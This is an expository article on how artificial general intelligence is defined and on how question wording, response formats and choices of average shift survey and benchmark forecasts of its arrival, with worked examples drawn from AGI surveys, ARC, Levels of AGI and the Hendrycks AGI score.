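# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and how question wording changes forecasts of its arrival and risks

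## What a forecast of AGI depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a computer system that could match people across a wide range of work, whereas most software handles one kind of problem. People have not agreed on a more precise definition. Estimates of when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be come largely from surveys of AI researchers and from panels and websites that collect forecasts. The people who write the questions define AGI in different ways, and some have not defined it at all.

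In 2011, the writer James Barrat and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel surveyed participants in AGI-11, that year's conference on AGI research, without defining AGI. They emailed two questions after the event, and *AGI-11 survey* (Mills 2018) records the wording. Respondents completed the sentence "I believe that AGI (however I define it) will be effectively implemented" with one of five answers: before 2030, 2030–2049, 2050–2099, after 2100, or never. Sixty people replied, out of more than 200 registrations. Nearly half chose "before 2030", and nearly 90% expected AGI before 2100. Asked whether AGI, again "however I define it", would be a net positive for humankind, about 85% answered "true".

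Nobody can tell what these sixty people agreed on, because they may have meant different things by AGI. One may have pictured a program that converses like a person, another a machine that does every job, and both could tick "before 2030". Two people who expected the same machines in 2029 could tick different boxes if only one of them would call those machines AGI. In 2030, each respondent will be able to judge their forecast by their own definition. The form also didn't let respondents indicate how confident they were, so someone who leaned slightly towards the 2020s gave the same answer as someone who was certain. Many of the respondents' comments were complaints about the survey's structure.

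### Where the term came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" has been loosely defined since its earliest known use, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about weapons written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. AI researchers took no notice of the paper, in which Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and artificial general intelligence could destabilise a confrontation between evenly matched powers. According to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of definitions by year, he used the phrase to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

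In a blog post of 28 August 2011, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Springer published the book under that title in 2005, according to Goertzel, or in 2007, according to the broadcaster TRT World. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later.

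Pennachin and Goertzel wanted to distinguish their subject from "narrow AI", meaning programs for tasks such as chess or medical diagnosis. In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which they edited, they describe the goal as a program that solves "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains" and controls itself autonomously. This description works well enough for identifying a research programme, but it can't be used to date AGI's arrival because it doesn't specify how many domains make a variety or how well the program must do in them. Goertzel knew this, writing in the same month as the AGI-11 conference that no real intelligence is ever totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means.

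### What an operational definition adds

A forecaster needs an operational definition of AGI, which states what observations would show that it exists. With such a definition, all forecasters can consider the same event, and someone can later judge whether their forecasts were right. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus depend on being able to judge forecasts, so each of their questions has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome.

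Goertzel had been more specific two years before AGI-11. He and his co-authors surveyed 21 participants in the AGI-09 conference about four milestones, which The Kurzweil Library's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) lists as passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the participants agreed little about the order in which these would come, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others. This disagreement within one research community about four plausible readings of "human-level AI or better" is a good reason to distrust a question that lets each respondent choose a reading without stating it.

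Even a named milestone can be too loosely defined. The Turing test milestone, "carrying on a conversation well enough to pass as a human", doesn't specify how long the conversation lasts or who it is with. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and with another person for five minutes, then guessed which was which. A forecaster who imagined an hour of questioning by experts was predicting something much harder.

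Strict criteria that anyone can verify cover less than the broad idea behind them, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. A narrower target is easier to reach, so they expect forecasting platforms to produce earlier dates than surveys with expansive definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World that such differences hardly mattered while AGI was very far off, but that they become relevant as it gets closer. A ten-year gap between two definitions matters far more in a forecast for 2035 than in one for 2100.

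### Event, wording and response format

The date a person gives for AGI can depend on the event the question defines, the words used to describe it, and the required answer format.

A forecast of AGI depends on which event is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; people widely use it; and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. AI researchers usually forecast the first event and economists the third, so an AI researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct. Capability and use are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe a question about the "full automation of labor" in a large survey as requiring economic deployment, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who ran the survey and reported it in *Thousands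 of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

Wording can affect a forecast even when the event being forecast stays the same. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller polled AI experts in the early 2010s, they avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" in the questionnaire. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes their explanation that terms already in use would tie the questions to certain groups or opinions. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" instead and defined it by what a machine can do.

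Response format is the least visible of the three factors. A survey can offer fixed choices, as Barrat and Goertzel did, or ask for a year or a percentage. Grace and colleagues start from the view that framing can greatly influence answers, especially when the question is complex, as questions about the future of work surely are.

Two forecasts of AGI may differ because the questions define different events, use different words or have different formats. If the events differ, the forecasts can give different dates without conflicting. If only the words or the format differ, a gap between the answers is a framing effect, and at least one answer is wrong. These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a change of words may lead readers to picture a different event. Some disagreement also comes from the forecasters rather than the questions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people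 with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Median dates and cumulative probability

A careful forecaster usually assigns each year a probability that AGI will have arrived by then, rather than settling on a single year. This cumulative probability never falls from one year to the next. The median date is the year in which it reaches 50%. A median date of 2050 means that AGI is judged as likely to arrive by 2050 as to arrive later or never. It does not mean that AGI is likely to arrive in 2050 itself.

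In 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, surveyed participants at its conference on the impacts of machine intelligence. It asked them for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* gives the median answers as 2028, 2050 and 2150. For the 50% chance, a quarter of the participants answered 2040 or earlier, and a quarter answered 2080 or later.

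Each participant has a median date, and 2050 is the median of those dates across participants. Researchers use the middle answer because a few very late years can pull the mean much later. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median answer for the 50% year was 2040 and the mean was 2081, according to the results posted online by PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Both figures leave out seven people who ticked "never", although a median, unlike a mean, could have included them as answers later than any year.

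Grace and colleagues pool forecasts another way. They collect three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fit a smooth cumulative curve (a gamma distribution) to them, average everyone's curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. The result can differ from the median of the respondents' own median dates. Suppose three people give 90%, 50% and 4% for an event by 2040. The middle person's median date is 2040, but the average probability by then is only 48%, so the pooled curve crosses 50% a little later.

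### Giving different people different questions

To test whether wording or format changes answers, researchers write two versions of a question and randomly assign one to each respondent, as in a medical trial. The two groups will then differ only by chance in seniority, field, optimism and everything else, so a gap between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the question. Comparing two separate surveys is much weaker evidence, because the people, the year and the questions may all differ.

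Grace and colleagues varied the question format in their late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Half the respondents estimated the probability of reaching each milestone by fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead). The other half estimated the number of years until the probability of reaching each milestone was 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent kept the same format throughout, to limit confusion. Both halves read the same milestone descriptions, so a consistent gap between their answers is an effect of format.

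The design cannot show which version of a question produces more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which of their two formats is more accurate, and they give them equal weight. The design also cannot establish that two differently worded questions are about the same event. Deciding that requires reading the questions and arguing about what they mean.

### One forecaster, three dates

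An invented forecaster shows how far apart honest answers can lie. She thinks that software is improving quickly, that robots will take longer, and that firms, laws and habits will take longer still. Her beliefs look like this:

| Event | by 2032 | by 2045 | by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all work that people do remotely, at a computer | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Machines can do every task, physical ones included | 15% | 50% | 75% |
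| Machines have actually replaced workers in every task | 3% | 20% | 50% |

Her median dates are 2032, 2045 and 2060. If three pollsters each applied the label "AGI" to a different row, they could report her as a believer in imminent AGI, a moderate and a sceptic. The 28-year spread comes from the different definitions, not from bias or a change of mind. It would be a mistake to average the three dates, or to call the first hype and the last caution.

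### When two answers cannot both be right

Some combinations of dates do reveal an error. Suppose that event A implies event B, so that once A has happened B must have happened too, at the same time or earlier. Then for any year $t$:

$$P(A \text{ by } t) \le P(B \text{ by } t)$$

If A cannot happen before B, every possible future in which A has happened by 2045 is also one in which B has, so B must be at least as likely as A by that year. The same is true of every other year, so A's median date cannot be earlier than B's. The invented forecaster's dates are consistent with this rule. Machines that can do every task can do remote work, and she puts "every task" 13 years after remote work. Machines that have replaced workers in every task must be able to do every task, and she puts the replacement another 15 years later.

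Suppose a man gives machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2045 and later, in reply to a differently worded question, gives them a 35% chance of being able to do all remote work by then. His answers are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can also do all remote work, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first. If he treated his percentages as fair prices for bets, he would lose money whatever happened. He would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if machines can do every task by 2045, and sell for 35 cents a ticket worth a dollar if they can do all remote work by then, leaving him down 15 cents. If both events happen, he collects a dollar and owes a dollar, and if neither happens, he collects and owes nothing, so he loses 15 cents in either case. If only the remote-work event happens, he owes another dollar and loses $1.15 in total.

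The rule also applies when different people answer the two questions, provided each person is randomly assigned one. If everyone's beliefs follow the rule, so do the population's average probabilities and median dates, and two random groups should depart from it only by chance. A large reversal means that the groups' answers contradict each other, even though no one person gave contradictory answers.

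Passing the test proves little, because a forecaster could answer 2032, 2045 and 2060 in one response format and 2050, 2070 and 2100 in another for the same events, and be coherent both times. Failing it shows incoherence only if A really implies B and both questions carry the same assumptions. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that science escapes major disruption. Assuming it does, he gives "every task" a 50% chance by 2045 and "all remote work" 55%. If disruption comes, he gives "all remote work" 5%. Asked about every task with the no-disruption assumption attached, he would answer 50%. Asked about remote work without that assumption, he would answer 40% (0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 5%). These answers appear to fail the test even though his beliefs are coherent.

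Respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave a pooled median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. If an occupation is made up of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first, but Grace and colleagues call the relation between tasks and occupations debatable. The questions also differed in another way, since only the one about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

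## Definitions based on mental ability

Grace and colleagues defined their milestones by the tasks or occupations that machines could take over. Other researchers define AGI, or the intelligence it would require, by what a system can do or learn, whether or not anyone would pay for the result. Some measure how well a system achieves goals, while others measure how efficiently it learns, how it ranks among skilled people, or how it scores on psychological tests. A system can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another.

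### Success across environments

Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI to Goertzel, wrote *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with Marcus Hutter. They wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any system, whether a person, a rat or a program. After gathering definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, they reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a maze.

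To turn the sentence into mathematics, they let the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. In a game of guessing coin tosses, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. The agent always has the same aim, to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment pays for different behaviour and the agent has to find out which. Its universal intelligence is

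$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

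The weights have to be unequal because equal weights over infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. If simpler environments carry more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average.

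Suppose that only three environments existed. One pays for pressing the left button, and its shortest program is 2 bits long. Another pays for alternating between left and right (3 bits), and the last pays for winning at chess (6 bits). Real programs would be far longer, but the arithmetic would be the same. A chess computer that can do nothing else earns 0, 0 and 1 in the three environments. A simple learner that keeps track of which recent moves have paid earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0. Their scores are

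$$\Upsilon(\text{chess computer}) = \tfrac{1}{64} \times 1 \approx 0.016$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{learner}) = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.8 = 0.325$$

The learner's score is about 21 times as high, which is the kind of ranking Legg and Hutter intended. They expected IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

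Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ for a real system. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can compute $K$ in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition, not a test, and they suggested estimating the score from a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that work in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and conceded that building a practical test "is not straightforward".

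The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Suppose the machine has the rules of chess built in, so that the chess environment needs only 1 bit while the two button games need 5 and 6. The chess computer now scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.04, which reverses their ranking although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could reorder agents. But changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, and they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents as long as the machine was simple. Even a few bits matter here, however, because saving 5 bits on chess multiplied its weight by 32. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved that the effect can be extreme. AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning machine, has the highest possible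 score by construction, yet on a suitably chosen reference machine it scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy, however stupid, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Even with a sensible machine, the weights favour trivial environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits, which is about twelve characters. Running a laboratory or arguing a court case presumably takes a longer description than that, so the abilities most people associate with AGI would barely affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether, but welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments.

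The scale has no mark for human level, which is a bigger problem for forecasting. Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would score. They thought people might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. A survey could ask when machines will exceed a given value of $\Upsilon$, but nobody could say which value to choose.

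### Efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition on a different kind of efficiency. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which depends on four things: the scope of tasks, how hard it is to generalise to them, the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with) and its experience. Roughly, if two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

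Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet argues that developers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or training data to give a system as much skill as they like, which hides how well it generalises. A program trained on every textbook, exam and court judgment ever published might get top marks in medicine and law, but need ten thousand practice rounds to learn a new card game that a child picks up in ten minutes. By Chollet's definition, this program would not be very intelligent, and passing another hundred exams would not make it more so.

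Conversely, the definition would give a high rank to a system that learns very well but has not yet learned anything, even though it would be useless. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it. The definition is also difficult to apply literally, since someone would have to quantify everything the system knew beforehand.

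Chollet designed the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to avoid this difficulty by giving every solver the same starting point. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the left grid into the right one, such as filling in every closed outline. The solver has no other experience with the rule and has to infer it from these pairs, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on an explicit set of assumptions about the world, as close as possible to those people are born with, so that general knowledge would help neither people nor machines.

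Still, an ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which measures skill. *PotARCin* (2026) recounts that AI systems did poorly on the first set, ARC-AGI-1, for several years until reasoning models came close to solving all of it. ARC-AGI-2 was a response to systems that had beaten the first set by using more computing power. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, which is weak evidence of what 2026 systems can do. ARC-AGI-3 has since followed.

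*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. It measured efficiency by running cost, which is only a stand-in for knowledge and practice, but the result does show that accuracy scores can hide large differences between systems. *PotARCin* questions whether a system that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that if a system does well only on this type of puzzle, its score may reflect skill at the puzzles instead of general intelligence.

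### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a grid that sorts AI systems by performance and generality. It defines a system's performance as "how it compares to human-level performance for a given task" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025) and generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

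Above "no AI", the grid has five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than every human |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. The adapted grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso narrow systems, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a Superhuman narrow system. The cells for general systems at Expert level and above were still empty.

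*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) counts six principles behind the scheme. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not by how it works inside, so it need not be conscious. They consider performance and generality together. They count mental tasks and do not require a body, although *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that in their view physical abilities make a system more general. The system only has to be capable of the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. The tasks must have real-world value, whether social, economic or artistic. Finally, the scheme defines a series of stages rather than a single threshold. The answer to "When will AGI arrive?" therefore depends on the stage, and a forecaster has to know whether the question refers to Competent AGI or Virtuoso AGI.

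The percentiles refer to skilled adults rather than all adults. A program that translates from Finnish to Korean beats more than 99% of all adults, because hardly anyone can do it, but it might be below the 50th percentile among people who translate between these languages for a living.

The grid's generality axis is cruder. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to its having only two categories, narrow and general, and propose five levels of generality instead. A system might reach the 99th percentile on 70 of 100 tasks and the 20th percentile on the other 30. It would hardly be narrow, but whether it counted as general at the Virtuoso level would depend on how many tasks had to reach the threshold and who chose the tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* adds a column between narrow and general for such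 cases and places medical systems, among others, in it.

Choosing the tasks also requires a value judgement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) lists *Levels of AGI* among the accounts that start with "seemingly neutral goals", in this case a common language for comparing models and assessing risks. But people who agree on the language may still disagree about which tasks have social or artistic worth, and a system's place on the grid can change depending on which tasks they choose.

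### Ten abilities and a single score

Psychologists have spent more than a century deciding which tests belong in a measure of general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about machines has mostly taken no notice. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did take notice. They define AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities according to how people's results on many different tests go together. They adapt ten broad abilities from it, give each a maximum of 10 points, and call a total of 100% AGI. Their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were as follows:

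| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage means retaining new information from recent experience. A typical test is to describe the main conflict in a film the user showed the system last weekend. Both models scored zero on storage. Retrieval means accessing knowledge the system already has. Both models earned points for producing ideas quickly but none for avoiding invented facts.

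GPT-5's total score is more than double GPT-4's, but the total doesn't show that GPT-5 lacks one ability entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and would suffer from a form of "amnesia". They add that developers cover up such gaps with "capability contortions", such as feeding an entire codebase into the model's working memory every time because the model can't remember the code from one day to the next.

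Equal weights also give little weight to the ability that matters most to Chollet. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 points. Induction, the part that involves discovering a hidden rule, is worth 4 of those points. A system with full marks on everything except induction would score 96%, which looks very close to AGI, but it would rank low under Chollet's definition.

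The definition also fits some people badly. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, not just someone with a college degree. Many educated adults would therefore fall short of the definition's own standard of "a well-educated adult". A deaf professor would lose most or all of the 10 points for auditory processing, but few people would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

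Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed exam, and let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available. They argue that a fixed dataset covers its subject poorly and that developers can train on it. They accept that different graders may arrive at different scores, so a question on a forecasting website about "100% on the AGI score" would have to name the grader.

### How the choice of average changes the score

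Adding up ten equally weighted abilities amounts to taking their ordinary average, the arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He replaces it with a family of averages. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

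With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores reduce the result more. At $p = 0$, where the formula needs a limit, it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$, the result approaches the lowest score. A system with 57% in every ability scores 57% under all of these means. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth scores 90% under the arithmetic mean and 0% under the geometric mean, because the product of its scores is zero.

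Fourati applied these averages to the two models' scores, starting from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%. He also averaged the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and recommends this figure, the area under the curve, as the best single summary.

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
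| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because its score for memory storage is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth and gets 16%. He suggests thinking of this constant as the smallest competence a test could detect. The choice of constant has a large effect, even among values that no test of GPT-5 could tell apart. With the ten scores in the table of abilities above, replacing the zero with one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 15%, while 1% of full marks gives 39% and a millionth of a millionth gives 4%.

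The harsher averages also depend on how finely the tester divides mental ability. Suppose that storage and retrieval were one ability called memory, with the weight of both. GPT-5 would score 4 points out of 20 for it, or 20%. Its arithmetic mean would stay at 57%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 49%. Dividing abilities further lowers the scores. When Fourati applied a harsher average to the components of each ability, GPT-5's score for auditory processing fell from about 60% to almost nothing, and its score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all the components counted equally. He concludes that the published scores are inflated. The results are consistent with that, but any system that lacks a few specific skills would show similar drops if the tester made the categories small enough.

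Fourati supports his preferred summary by pointing out that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the two tests have no common unit, so their percentages need not be similar.

Fourati's basic complaint, that an average can hide serious weaknesses, holds up better. Psychologists have found that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so a person's average seldom hides a large gap. AI models don't share this pattern. GPT-5, for example, has full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point. They describe equal weighting as one choice among many, warn that the total could mislead, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it. Fourati also grants that no single number can capture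 general intelligence.

Under the definition as written, the choice of average affects how near AGI looks but not when it arrives, because all these averages reach 100% only when every ability does. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. Extrapolating each mean to 100% would therefore give different years for the same event. If a survey set the bar at 90% instead of 100%, the choice of average would also change the event being forecast.

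### A profile measured against people

Google DeepMind returned to the subject with a method that gives no total score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris and Legg, argue that existing attempts, such as those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. Their framework measures AI systems relative to people. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had wanted an absolute scale, because a relative score like IQ seemed unsuitable for machines that might outperform each other many times over.

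It divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Testers would give a system several tasks for each faculty, with questions that developers have never seen. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

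A comparison between people and machines is fair only if both have the same tools. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues want to test systems with their built-in tools because it is becoming impractical to separate a model from everything around it. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends partly on what its developers have attached to it.

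The profiles that Burnell and colleagues present describe three imaginary systems. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests for other faculties are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. The day after the paper's date, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to build the missing tests. The claim that these ten faculties are the ones that matter for real work is still a hypothesis, and Burnell and colleagues call for studies to check it.

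They don't say which profile would count as AGI. They describe a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties as able to match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten as able to match almost anyone. Half the sample is above the median in any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 ($2^{10}$) would be above it in all ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true share would be larger, but still less than half unless the same people were above the median in every faculty. A forecaster who reads "above the human median in every faculty" as "about as capable as an average adult" would be picturing a weaker system than the question describes, and would probably give too early a date.

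## Definitions based on work and economic effect

Several researchers and companies define AGI by the work a machine can do or, in some versions, by how much the economy changes once machines do that work, rather than by abilities such as memory, attention and learning. Small differences in wording can move AGI's arrival date by years, even though these definitions look more concrete than the psychological ones.

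### Jobs as the test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. Machines pass it when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the share of those jobs they can do acceptably. The jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, the last of which a program without a body couldn't do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's article *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the test as more demanding than one Goertzel proposed in 2012, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

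Counting whole jobs can hide a lot of progress. If machines could do 95% of the work of every nurse, plumber and accountant, but each job included an indispensable duty they couldn't perform, the share of those jobs they could do would still be zero.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of work rather than jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019. This definition is probably the best known, but it doesn't specify how to measure "most".

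In a hypothetical economy with 100 workers and ten occupations, 40 workers do desk work in six of the occupations and earn $100,000 a year each. The other 60 do physical work in four occupations and earn $40,000 each. A program that outperforms people at all the desk work and none of the physical work would cover 60% of the occupations, 40% of the jobs and 62.5% of the wages. It would therefore count as AGI if "most" refers to occupations or pay, but not if it refers to workers. The phrase "economically valuable" suggests pay, but the charter doesn't specify which measure to use.

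In their own report, Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They call this similar to the charter's framing, but it omits the charter's phrase "highly autonomous" and lowers "outperform" to "at or above". A program that drafts contracts as well as any lawyer, but waits for a person to direct each step, could count towards their definition and fail the charter's. The difference also matters for risk, since Sarma and colleagues point out that a system might qualify as AGI on economic grounds without the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers.

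### Two definitions of high-level machine intelligence

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain that they coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for their poll of experts. They avoided "human-level" because it was elusive and met with resistance. They defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

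One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was, though Müller and Bostrom persuaded them to answer anyway. The complaint was reasonable, because a typical human can't perform surgery, and a machine that can't either would still match one. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession, which is a far higher standard, but the definition doesn't say so.

They later had doubts about "most" as well, and wrote that it might have been better to specify whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. In the invented economy, the desk-work program meets the first condition because it covers six of the ten occupations, but it fails the second because those six employ only 40 of the 100 workers.

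The AI Impacts surveys, which Grace and colleagues ran, also use the term HLMI, but for something much harder to achieve. In these surveys, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, "e.g. being accepted as a jury member". Without this exemption, a law reserving jury service for people could keep HLMI from ever arriving, but respondents still have to decide what else the exemption covers. Many people would rather confess to a human priest or watch human tennis players, and a respondent could count that preference as an intrinsic advantage or as a taste that might fade.

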